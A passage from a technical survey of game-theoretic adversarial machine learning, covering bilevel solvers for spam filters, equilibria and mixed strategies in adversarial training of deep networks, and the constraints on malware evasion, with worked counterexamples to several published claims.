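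With many constraints, there are too many such combinations to try one by one. A solver can instead use the Fischer–Burmeister equation, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a-b=0$, which holds exactly when $a$ and $b$ are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. Setting $a=\beta$ and $b=x'-0.8$ replaces the last three conditions with one equation.

If $f$ is convex in $x'$ and the constraints are convex and well behaved, the points that satisfy the KKT conditions are exactly the best responses. If $f$ isn't convex, other points can satisfy them too. An adversary with the cost $(x'^2-1)^2$ has best responses at $-1$ and $1$, but the slope is also zero at $x'=0$, a local maximum. The learner might plan for a response the adversary would never choose.

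Minimizing over $w$ and $x'$ together also gives the optimistic solution, because the solver can choose whichever tied response is best for the learner. In the two-point example, the solver would return $w=1$. A pessimistic version needs further conditions to describe the tied response that harms the learner most, and solvers for the resulting problem generally search only for stationary points.

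### Value functions and penalties

Another approach uses the lowest cost the data generator can achieve, $v(w)=\min_{x'}f(w,x')$. A response is best exactly when $f(w,x')\le v(w)$. This is true even if $f$ isn't convex, but calculating $v(w)$ then requires a global minimum. To find a pessimistic solution, a penalty method minimizes

$$\max_{x'}\ \Big[F(w,x')-\rho\big(f(w,x')-v(w)\big)\Big]$$

over $w$. The larger $\rho$ is, the less a harmful response can cost the data generator above its minimum.

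*A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* turns this idea into an algorithm called SiPBA. It replaces $v(w)$ with $f(w,z)$, where $z$ is another response the algorithm chooses to lower the data generator's cost. Extra terms with a small weight $\sigma$ keep the solution for $x'$ and $z$ unique. Each round takes one step in $x'$ to increase the bracketed expression, then one step each in $z$ and $w$ to reduce it. Over the rounds, $\rho$ grows and $\sigma$ shrinks. SiPBA needs no second derivatives and never has to solve the data generator's problem fully.

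The proofs require $f$ to be convex in $x'$ and $F$ to be strongly concave in $x'$. Under these and some further conditions, exact solutions of the smoothed problems approach pessimistic solutions. The guarantee for the algorithm is weaker, since it only shows that some iterates approach a relaxed form of stationarity. On a synthetic problem with the required curvature and 100 variables per player, SiPBA reached the target accuracy in all ten runs and took about one second on average. An older gradient method with an inner loop also succeeded every time but took 87 seconds. Two methods based on KKT conditions each succeeded only once.

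The theorem doesn't cover spam classification, because the learner's hinge or logistic loss is convex in the data for a linear filter and so can't be strongly concave. The spam results therefore show only how SiPBA performs in practice. In each trial, the filter was trained on one collection and tested on all four. The table gives each method's average accuracy in percent, using the better of the two losses.

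| Training collection | SiPBA | Solver from 2011 | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| TREC 2007 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 57.7 |
| Enron | 77.4 | 76.8 | 72.3 |
| Linguistics list | 75.0 | 72.9 | 57.1 |

Both game methods do much better than the ordinary classifier on unfamiliar collections, and they differ only slightly from each other. That difference may not come from the solver, because the SiPBA version measures the sender's changes only along the main directions of variation in the data, while the 2011 version measures them in full.

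### Implicit differentiation

A learner can also follow the slope of its own cost, provided it includes the effect of $w$ on the response. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{dw}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial x'}\,\frac{dx'}{dw} .$$

The unknown term is $dx'/dw$. At an unconstrained best response, $\partial f/\partial x'=0$. This equation must still hold after a small change in $w$, and differentiating it gives

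$$\frac{dx'}{dw}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x'^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x'\,\partial w} .$$

Consider the Nash equilibrium of the one-point game with the penalty $0.25w^2$ and no limit on the data, where $w=1$ and $x'=0.5$. The learner's partial derivative there is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}=2x'(wx'-1)+0.5w=-0.5+0.5=0,$$

so a Nash player has no reason to move. The second derivatives of $f$ are $2w^2+2=4$ and $4wx'=2$, so the response changes at the rate $-2/4=-0.5$. Since $\partial F/\partial x'=2w(wx'-1)=-1$, the total derivative is $0+(-1)(-0.5)=0.5$. It is positive, so a leader lowers its weight and eventually reaches the Stackelberg solution at 0.64.

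With many features, the second derivatives form matrices, and the learner solves a linear system at each step. This requires $f$ to be twice differentiable, the system's matrix to be invertible, and the adversary's response to be at least locally unique. Constraints can cause these requirements to fail at isolated points. For example, when the feature can't fall below 0.8, the response changes at a rate of $-0.64$ just below $w=0.5$ and doesn't change just above it. Even with exact derivatives, gradient descent may reach only a local minimum.

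### Differentiating through the attack

If the best response has no formula, the learner can simulate the adversary's search for it and differentiate through every step. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, replace the best response with the result of $T$ gradient steps:

$$x'_t=x'_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}(w,x'_{t-1}),\qquad t=1,\dots,T .$$

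Each step depends on $w$, so the chain rule gives the derivative of $x'_T$ with respect to $w$. In the one-point game at $w=1$, starting from the original feature $x'=1$ with $\eta=0.1$, the learner would calculate these values:

| Attack steps | Response $x'_T$ | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

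With too few attack steps, the learner trains against a weaker adversary than the real one. In this game the steps converge only if the step size $\eta$ is less than $1/(1+w^2)$, which is 0.5 at $w=1$ but below 0.01 at $w=10$.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua calculate the derivative in two ways. The backward method stores all $T$ attack steps and works back through them, so its running time barely depends on the number of weights, but its memory use grows with $T$. The forward method updates the derivative alongside each attack step and discards the old steps. It is slower when the adversary controls many numbers, and it must store a derivative for each combination of a weight and a number the adversary controls.

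They tested the backward method on 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score. A rival producer alters the measurements to bring the predicted quality as close to 0 as possible. The training set had 3,263 wines, so the adversary controlled 35,893 numbers. Training took 131.6 seconds on average, with 100 attack steps for each of 350 weight updates. As the adversary put more weight on its target, the error of ridge regression, which ignores the adversary, rose while the leader's error stayed almost constant. The paper reports these errors only as curves.

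This test favours the leader, because the leader was given the adversary's exact costs. It also doesn't test the method on a difficult adversary, because with squared losses and a squared transformation cost the best response has a closed form, as in SPG-LS.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua state that the attack steps converge to the best response at a rate of order $1/T$ if that response is unique and the gradient steps always point towards it. They have no such result for the learner's updates. On the wine data, the updates settled within 150 steps from 20 random starting points, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the solution is globally optimal.

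Gradient methods have also done well in other games. In three kinds of game with several followers, *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) found better solutions with gradient descent than with a method that reformulates the followers' problem.

If the adversary has several best responses, the result depends on where the simulated attack starts. In the two-point example, an attack that starts at $x'=1$ stops as soon as the feature reaches 0 or just below it, because the adversary can't gain anything more. The learner then trains against nearly the least harmful best response, so its solution is close to the optimistic one even if the modeler didn't choose the optimistic formulation.

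### A pessimistic filter for spam and fake reviews

The 2024 model of Benfield and colleagues allows several best responses and assumes that the adversary picks the one that harms the learner most. The adversary writes new messages instead of altering old ones. For each word $j$ it chooses two numbers, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, and the word's value in a generated message is

$$\frac{\tanh\!\big(\alpha_j(u-\beta_j)\big)+1}{2},$$

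where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn before the game and then fixed. If $\alpha_j$ is large, the value is close to 1 when $u$ exceeds $\beta_j$ and close to 0 otherwise, so $\beta_j$ controls how often the word appears. This formula turns yes-or-no features into a smooth function of the adversary's choices. The learner trains on both the real and the generated messages.

Write $\theta$ for all the adversary's parameters. To find a solution, the solver looks for values that satisfy

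$$\nabla_wF=0,\qquad \nabla_\theta F=\zeta^2\,\nabla_\theta f,\qquad \nabla_\theta f=0 .$$

The last equation is the adversary's first-order condition, and the middle one is meant to select the most harmful best response. The system has more equations than unknowns, so the solver uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which reduces the sum of squared errors.

The experiments used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. The filters were trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each collection and tested on later years. They used the 1,000 most common words. The number of items the adversary generated was between 5% and 25% of the number of spam messages or fake reviews in the training set. The baselines were logistic regression and Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter.

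Performance was measured by the $P_4$ score,

$$P_4=\frac{4\,c\,a}{4\,c\,a+(c+a)(m+b)},$$

where $a$ is the number of legitimate messages accepted and, as before, $c$, $m$ and $b$ count spam caught, spam missed and legitimate mail blocked. Unlike the F-measure, $P_4$ is 0 for a filter that blocks everything.

On email up to 2001, the new filter generally matched logistic regression or did worse. From 2003 on, it beat the 2011 filter every year with at least one amount of generated spam. On the reviews, the 2011 filter was better from 2004 to 2006. From 2007, the new filter matched or beat it with at least one amount, and from 2012 to 2014 with every amount. Choosing the best amount for each test year makes the new filter look better than it would in practice, since a provider can't know that amount in advance. Small amounts, 5% or 7.5%, usually did best.

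However, these gains probably do not come from a pessimistic Stackelberg solution. Since $\nabla_\theta f=0$, the middle equation reduces to $\nabla_\theta F=0$, and $\zeta$ has no effect. In the one-point game, the first and last equations give the Nash equilibrium, $w=1$ and $x'=0.5$. But $\partial F/\partial x'$ is $-1$ there, so the system has no solution, although the game has a Stackelberg solution at $w=0.64$.

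The theorem behind the equations excludes this case by assuming that the adversary's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from its best responses. A smooth cost without constraints is flat at its minimum and rises more slowly, so it can meet the assumption only if it is constant nearby. The assumption therefore excludes almost every game of interest.

Benfield and colleagues found that their solver converged to the required accuracy in every case they examined, possibly because of the generator's shape. They started with $\alpha_j=1000$, which makes the tanh curve so steep that its slope is practically zero once $u$ is more than about 0.02 from $\beta_j$. The gradients in $\theta$ can therefore nearly vanish far from any best response. In fact, the adversary has no best response to a filter with non-zero weights, because it can always lower its cost slightly by making suspicious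 words a little rarer. The solver may mostly be training the filter on extra spam that resembles its starting sample, which would fit the finding that performance was highly sensitive to the starting values of $\beta_j$.

The paper's example of several best responses also doesn't test pessimism. In it, two settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ generate exactly the same message, so the learner's cost is the same whichever the adversary picks.

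### Limits on rewording

Benfield and colleagues' 2025 model starts from real messages and requires each altered message to keep a minimum cosine similarity to its original. They tested thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and let the adversary alter up to ten messages. Across 100 random starting points, the filter's results varied much less than those of the 2024 model.

This consistency may come partly from staying close to an ordinary filter. With two altered messages and a threshold of 0.999, the Euclidean distance between the median scores of $P_4$ and logistic regression was only about 0.014. If the scores differed equally in each of the eight test years, the difference would be about 0.005 per year.

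Limiting cosine similarity is also not enough, because it constrains only the vector's direction. If any allowed direction has a negative score, the sender can lower its loss indefinitely by lengthening the vector, so again it has no best response. Limiting the length as well would solve this problem. Benfield and colleagues also claim that the set of allowed messages isn't convex, but their proof applies only to negative thresholds. At the thresholds they tested, the set is a convex cone.

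The same limit appears in the regression model of *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), which the paper illustrates with house valuations. An owner who lives 4 km from a station might claim to live closer to it. Because the model is linear, the owner could also multiply every feature by 1.2, which would raise the valuation by 20% and keep the similarity at exactly 1. If the honest valuation and the owner's target are both positive, the owner can always reach the target by scaling the features. Every best response then gives the same prediction, so the optimistic and pessimistic learners have the same loss.

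### Learning the response through play

All these methods require the learner to know the adversary's cost function. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies a leader who doesn't know this function and can only watch how the follower adapts. The follower responds to the average of the leader's past play. This average changes slowly, so the leader can't quickly find out how the follower would respond to a very different strategy. Earlier work had shown that even approximating the global Stackelberg value can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of follower actions.

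Ananthakrishnan and colleagues look instead for a local solution, a strategy that no small change would improve by much. Under assumptions that exclude unusually awkward games, they prove that their algorithm finds one in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. The number of rounds still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their result covers games with finitely many actions, so a provider could use it to choose among a fixed set of filters, but not directly to choose a filter's weights.

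## Equilibria for deep networks

The equilibrium results for linear models rely heavily on convexity. A deep network passes its input through many layers, so its loss is generally not convex in the weights, and the attacker's gain is generally not concave in the data. The linear results therefore don't settle which equilibria exist for deep networks or whether training can reach them.

The game in question is adversarial training. An attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to each input, for example a change to an image too slight for people to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. The learner minimizes the average worst-case loss,

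$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The network $f_w$ scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. The attack radius $\varepsilon$ is usually the most that each pixel can change, and for small colour images it is often set to 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The learner and attacker play a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the learner moves first and the attacker responds separately for each input.

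In practice, the attacker replies with a series of gradient steps that increase the loss. The learner then takes a gradient step on $w$ as if the attacked inputs were fixed. Unlike the leaders in the previous section, the learner does not need to calculate how the reply changes with $w$, because the attacker has already maximized the same loss, so small changes in the reply have no first-order effect on it. This shortcut is valid if the attack is the unique maximizer of the loss, but attacks on networks may find only a local maximum.

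### When the order of play matters

In the adversarial support vector machine, the learner's loss was the same whichever player moved first. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use a simple function to show that this can fail without convexity. The learner picks a number $w$, the attacker picks a number $x$, and the learner's loss is $\sin(w+x)$. If the learner moves first, the attacker can always bring the sum to $\pi/2$, where the loss is 1. If the attacker moves first, the learner can bring the sum to $-\pi/2$, where the loss is $-1$. Therefore

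$$\min_w\max_x\ \sin(w+x)=1,\qquad \max_x\min_w\ \sin(w+x)=-1 .$$

The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because the loss would have to be both $-1$, the lowest value the learner can reach, and $1$, the highest the adversary can reach. It has no local one either. Wherever both slopes are zero, the loss curves upwards in both $w$ and $x$ or downwards in both, but at a local equilibrium it can't curve downwards in $w$ or upwards in $x$.

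The gap disappears when both players can use mixed strategies. If the learner chooses $w=0$ or $w=\pi$ with equal probability, its expected loss is $\tfrac12\sin x+\tfrac12\sin(x+\pi)=0$ for every $x$. The attacker can guarantee 0 in the same way, so these two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

### A best network for the leader

The learner in the sine game still has a best first move. Every $w$ is one, since they all lead to a loss of 1. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that a best first move also exists for a network with a fixed structure, a continuous loss, and weights between $-E$ and $E$. Each input has a worst attack because the loss is continuous and the allowed changes form a compact set. The worst-case loss is continuous in the weights, which also come from a compact set, so some network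 minimizes it and thus solves the adversarial training problem above.

The proof treats the change as a function of the input alone, so the match with adversarial training is exact only if each input has one possible label. Adversarial training lets the change depend on the label too, and doing the same in the proof removes this restriction.

The limit $E$ guarantees that a solution exists, and it also affects the solution. The usual loss for networks is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If a network classifies every attacked input correctly, multiplying the weights in its last layer by a number above 1 lowers this loss. There would then be no best network without the limit, and the best network within the limit has at least one weight at the limit.

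Gao and colleagues also claim that with one particular loss, the leader's network has the highest possible adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs on which no allowed attack succeeds. The loss is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. A small example with illustrative numbers contradicts this. Let a one-layer network compute the score $wx+b$, with both parameters between $-1$ and $1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Three data points have $x=1$ and label $1$, and one has $x=0$ and label $-1$. With two classes the margin loss is $-y(wx+b)$, and its worst-case sum over the four points is

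$$-3w-2b+0.4\,|w| .$$

The minimum is at $w=b=1$, where the network classifies all four points as positive and has an adversarial accuracy of 75%. With $w=1$ and $b=-0.5$, the adversarial accuracy is 100%. The average margin improves when the network becomes more confident about three points, even if it gets the fourth wrong.

They prove a simpler result about the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. A network that minimizes a weighted sum of the worst-case and ordinary losses has an ordinary loss no higher than that of a network that minimizes the worst-case loss alone. Its worst-case loss can't be lower than the other network's, so if its ordinary loss were higher, its weighted sum would be higher too, and it wouldn't be minimizing that sum.

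### Why there may be no pure Nash equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that no deterministic classifier is optimally robust against all attacks. Gao and colleagues, studying nearly the same question, conclude that one exists. The results are compatible because the two groups define an optimal classifier differently.

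Pinot and colleagues study a game in which the learner can choose any continuous score function to minimize its error rate. The attacker can move each point by at most $\varepsilon$, but incurs a small penalty, either for each point it moves or for the distance it moves them. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure Nash equilibrium exists under either penalty.

The proof considers points near the decision boundary. An attacker penalized for each point it moves will move only those it can get across the boundary. The attack removes all positive points from the strip just inside the positive side, leaving only the negative points that the classifier already got wrong. The learner's best response is to label this strip negative. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

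Without the penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist. Suppose the two classes follow bell curves of equal width centred at $-1$ and $1$, with the boundary at 0 and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The attacker moves every point 0.5 towards the other class, including points too far from the boundary to cross it. The centres are now at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and 0 is still the best boundary. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial because it depends on the attacker making useless changes, which it can do without a penalty.

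A classifier in a Nash equilibrium must be the best response to the attack chosen against it. Gao and colleagues require only that no other network has a lower worst-case loss. In the sine game, every $w$ meets their requirement, but none is part of a pure Nash equilibrium. A provider that has to release one network and expects attackers to study it needs one that meets Gao and colleagues' requirement, so it can still have a best choice when no pure Nash equilibrium exists.

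Pinot and colleagues also infer from their theorem that the learner always does strictly worse if it moves first, but the theorem alone doesn't imply this. A game can lack an equilibrium because one player has no best choice. For example, a learner whose loss is $1/w$ can always lower it by increasing $w$, whoever moves first. The learner in Pinot and colleagues' game chooses from all continuous score functions, so it might not have a best choice either.

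### Mixed equilibria

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) drop the attacker's penalty and let both players randomize. The learner picks a distribution over classifiers. The attacker picks a distribution of altered data, and may send the same original point to several places within $\varepsilon$ of it. They prove that the game then has the same value whichever player moves first. The learner therefore has mixtures whose worst-case loss is arbitrarily close to this value, which gives approximate Nash equilibria.

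The proof works even if the networks are not convex, because the attacker's possible distributions form a convex and compact set and the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution. The loss must be bounded, non-negative and upper semicontinuous in the data, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses at points approaching it. A loss that counts errors is upper semicontinuous if a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

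The theorem guarantees an exact equilibrium under two further conditions. The set of classifiers must be compact, and the loss must be lower semicontinuous in the weights, which mirrors the condition on the data. A network with bounded weights and a continuous loss meets both conditions. The error rate is generally not lower semicontinuous in the weights, because it can jump up when a score falls to exactly zero. The theorem therefore guarantees only approximate equilibria for the error rate, unless the learner chooses among finitely many classifiers.

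| Work | Learner's choice | Attacker | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One network with bounded weights | Free moves within $\varepsilon$, after seeing the network | A Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Pinot and colleagues | One continuous score function | Pays for its moves | No pure Nash equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | A distribution over classifiers | Free moves within $\varepsilon$, possibly random | Approximate mixed Nash equilibria, and exact ones under further conditions |

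The first and third results can hold for the same network. The leader's loss with a single network is then at least as high as the value of the mixed game. In the sine game, for example, the loss is 1 and the mixed value is 0. Gao and colleagues also compare the game in which the attacker leads, and in their introduction they rank its value above that of the mixed game. If all the games have the same payoff, this ranking can't be right in general, because the value when the attacker leads is never higher than the mixed value, and in the sine game it is lower, at $-1$.

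### What a mixture gains

Pinot and colleagues show that with the penalty, a mixture of two classifiers can always beat a single one. Start with any classifier, and let the second be the learner's best response to the attack on the first. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda=0.3$ for each point the attacker moves, and the learner uses the first classifier with probability 0.8. Against the first classifier alone, moving a nearby point across the boundary gains the attacker $1-0.3=0.7$. Against the mixture, the same move fools only the first classifier, so the expected gain falls to $0.8-0.3=0.5$. This is still more than the 0.2 the attacker gets by leaving the point where it is, where only the second classifier gets it wrong. An attack that fools only the second classifier would gain $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, which is a loss. The argument works for any probability between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1,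 a range that is empty without a penalty.

Meunier and colleagues give an example in which mixing helps without a penalty, but it depends on limiting the learner to two classifiers. Half the data have label $-1$ and lie at 0. The other half have label $1$ and lie at $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. One classifier predicts $1$ only below $-\tfrac12$, and the other only above $\tfrac12$. Under attack, each is wrong on every point, while a coin toss between them is wrong 75% of the time. If the learner could also always predict $-1$, it would be wrong only half the time, and no mixture could do better, because the attacker can move all the data to 0. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that the general conditions under which a learner needs to randomize are still unknown.

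Both groups tested mixtures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, though their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55 for a mixture of two networks and 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, the accuracies were 0.80 and 0.83, respectively. A year later, Meunier and colleagues used the same attack radius but found an improvement of only slightly more than one percentage point. They selected the best of two runs for each setting, and training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training. The smaller gain is a reason not to rely on the larger one, but it doesn't refute it, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

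For a fixed list of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues prove that a gradient method finds the best mixture. After $T$ steps, the excess loss on the training data is at most

$$2\kappa+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\kappa$ is the error in estimating each classifier's loss under the worst attack. With three classifiers, $M=1$ and 10,000 steps, the second term is about 0.035. The first term can't be reduced by more steps, and Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst attack is usually NP-hard.

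Other methods simplify the game further. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts both players to a list of known attacks and defences, which reduces the game to a table that a linear program can solve. The solution offers no protection against attacks outside the list. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) keeps the players' infinite sets of choices and adds a regularization term.

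### Retraining that never settles

Adversarial training can fall into the same retraining cycle as the adversarial support vector machine. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan and colleagues, gives conditions under which this happens for a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a squared penalty on the weights. Given the label $y$, the features are independent and each feature $x_j$ has mean $y\mu_j$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_j|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then move its mean to or past zero.

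If a feature has $\mu_j=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the attacker moves its average to $-0.2y$ when the weight is positive and to $0.4y$ when it is negative. A learner that fully retrains therefore never gives the feature a weight of the same sign twice in a row. In each round, the squared change in the weight vector is at least the sum of the squared weights on such features. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough of these features, the regularization is strong enough, and $\varepsilon$ is more than twice their averages.

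At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts this feature by only $-0.1y$, which makes the feature's mean zero for both classes. The feature is then pure noise, and by Jensen's inequality any weight on it can only raise the learner's expected loss, so the learner gives it zero weight. The attacker has no reason to change its shift, since changing an unused feature doesn't affect the loss. An attacker that always responds to a non-zero weight never chooses this shift, because its best response to such a weight is to use the whole budget.

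This pure equilibrium doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. Balcan and colleagues point out that their own attacker alters data even when this doesn't change a prediction. If each change carried even a small penalty, the attacker would leave the unused feature alone. The feature would become informative again, the learner would use it, and the equilibrium would disappear.

Their result applies less directly to adversarial training as people usually run it, because the learner in the theorem retrains completely against one fixed attack. In practice, the learner takes a small step and then computes a new attack. In the example, small steps would push the weight towards zero from either side and keep it close to zero. Solving the leader's problem directly also avoids the cycle, as it did for the support vector machine, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the solution gives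 non-robust features no weight.

### What gradient methods can reach

Finding the leader's best network is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local solution that respects the order of play. A pair $(w^*,x^*)$ is a local minimax point of the learner's loss $f$ if there are a number $r_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(r)\to0$ as $r\to0$, such that

$$f(w^*,x)\ \le\ f(w^*,x^*)\ \le\ \max_{\|x'-x^*\|\le h(r)} f(w,x')$$

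for every $r\le r_0$ and all $w$ and $x$ within a distance $r$ of $w^*$ and $x^*$. By the left inequality, no small change improves the attack. By the right one, no small change in $w$ helps the learner once the attacker has adjusted its attack nearby. The attacker's adjustment can be larger than the learner's change, which is why $h(r)$ need not equal $r$.

One of their examples is $f(w,x)=-w^2+5wx-x^2$, where $w=x=0$ is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. If $x$ stayed at 0, the learner could lower its loss by changing $w$. But the attacker's best response to $w$ is $x=2.5w$, which makes the loss $5.25w^2$, and this is lowest at $w=0$.

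The simplest gradient method is gradient descent ascent, in which the learner steps downhill and the attacker steps uphill at the same time. Let the attacker's step size be $\gamma$ times the learner's. In this example, with very small steps, the players converge to the local minimax point if $\gamma>1$, circle around it if $\gamma=1$, and spiral away from it if $\gamma<1$. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the points where the method can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature in some direction of the attack. There is no such guarantee for a fixed $\gamma$, and the method may never settle.

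This supports the practice of running many attack steps for each step of the learner, but it doesn't show that training will converge or that the resulting network will be good if it does. The best solution for the leader may not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues give the example $f(w,x)=0.2wx-\cos x$. With $x$ limited to between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the learner does best at $w=0$, where $x=\pi$ and $x=-\pi$ are equally bad for it. If the attack finds $x=\pi$, a gradient step lowers $w$, and if it finds $x=-\pi$, the step raises $w$. The learner has to take both attacks into account to determine that it should stay at 0.

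A stronger result assumes an attack that always comes within $\epsilon$ of the true maximum. Gradient descent on $w$ then reaches a nearly stationary point of the worst-case loss. The bound on the squared slope is a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, plus a constant proportional to $\epsilon$ that more training can't remove. Such a point can still be far from the best one. The theorem also requires the gradient of the loss to change smoothly, but common networks with piecewise linear units have kinks. *Finding Second-Order Stationary Points in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives a method for finding approximate local minimax points, but it requires the loss to be strongly concave in the attack and to meet a further condition on its curvature, neither of which can be safely assumed for a deep network.

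### Different losses for opposed players

The results on gradient methods take the loss as given. The learner replaces the error count with a smooth surrogate, as in the Potsdam filters, and in most versions of adversarial training the attacker maximizes the same surrogate. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that it is a mistake for the attacker to maximize this surrogate.

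The cross-entropy is a sensible surrogate for the learner because it bounds the error from above. If the network misclassifies an input, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log2\approx0.69$. Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the error rate. However, an attacker who raises this bound is not guaranteed to cause more errors.

Suppose the attacker can choose between two changes to an image whose true class is the first of three:

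| Change | Probabilities of the three classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker that maximizes the cross-entropy picks change A, which doesn't fool the network. To cause an error, it should maximize the margin loss instead, which leads it to pick change B. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, and the network makes an error when this difference is positive. The problem doesn't arise with only two classes, as in the spam filters of earlier sections, because the cross-entropy then rises whenever the margin loss does.

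The margin loss suits the attacker but not the learner. The attacker works on one input at a time, and raising the margin loss on that input never moves it further from an error. The learner averages the loss over inputs, and in the four-point example it misclassified one point to gain confidence on the others. The two players therefore need different losses even though their aims are exactly opposed. This game is non-zero-sum because neither player can work directly with the error count, whereas in the Potsdam games the reason was that spammers want profit.

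Robey and colleagues write that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This is too strong if the attacker can find the true maximum of the cross-entropy, because a maximum below $\log2$ for some input means that no allowed change could make the network misclassify it. Practical attacks may miss the maximum, however, so a low loss under attack does not prove that the network is robust.

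Their formulation is a bilevel program in which each player has its own objective. They report that the resulting attack matches and sometimes beats the best existing attacks, and that networks trained with the formulation are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They claim its advantage for training is avoiding robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training data but falls on new data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, makes the same argument and describes the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive. The reasons for using separate losses are therefore more the logic of the attack and steadier training than higher robustness.

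*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) offers another explanation for robust overfitting, attributing it to an imbalance between the players after the learner reduces its step size. The network then memorizes non-robust features of the training data that don't carry over to new data. Similarly, in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, a learner that fits the latest attack too closely relies on non-robust features. Both explanations could be correct, since a learner could become too strong for its attacker partly because the attacker maximizes the wrong loss. One could test this by changing only the attacker's loss, not the step-size schedule, and checking whether the network still memorizes these features.

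*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* notes that earlier theory had analysed the Nash equilibria of adversarial training only in toy models, such as linear classifiers with Gaussian features. The existence theorems of Meunier and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues do cover deep networks, but they don't describe the equilibrium network or how to compute it. The more detailed result, that the classifier doesn't use non-robust features at equilibrium, so far requires a linear score and independent features.

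## Trials on malware detectors

Malware detection is much the same game as spam filtering, but the adversary has less freedom because a malicious program must still run after it is changed. A spammer can reword an offer in many ways and still sell something.

### What a working file rules out

Many detectors describe a file by yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a particular operating-system function. Like the words in an email, these features don't fit the convex action sets of the earlier games. Features can also depend on one another. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, give the example of a PDF detector that records both the file's size and the objects in it. Adding an object makes the file larger, so a model that lets the attacker set each feature separately includes impossible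 moves, such as shrinking a file only by adding an object.

As with spam, the distance between feature vectors is only a proxy for how much a change hurts the attacker. Tong and colleagues point out that padding a file can change its features a lot without affecting what it does, while removing a single script tag can disable it.

Researchers distinguish between two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack changes the feature vector directly. A working-file attack changes the file itself, and researchers then run the changed file in a sandbox, an isolated system, to check that it still behaves maliciously. The games in earlier sections use feature-space attacks, although the PDF test of randomized games allowed the attacker only to add keywords, so that the files would keep working.

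### A Stackelberg leader with yes-or-no features

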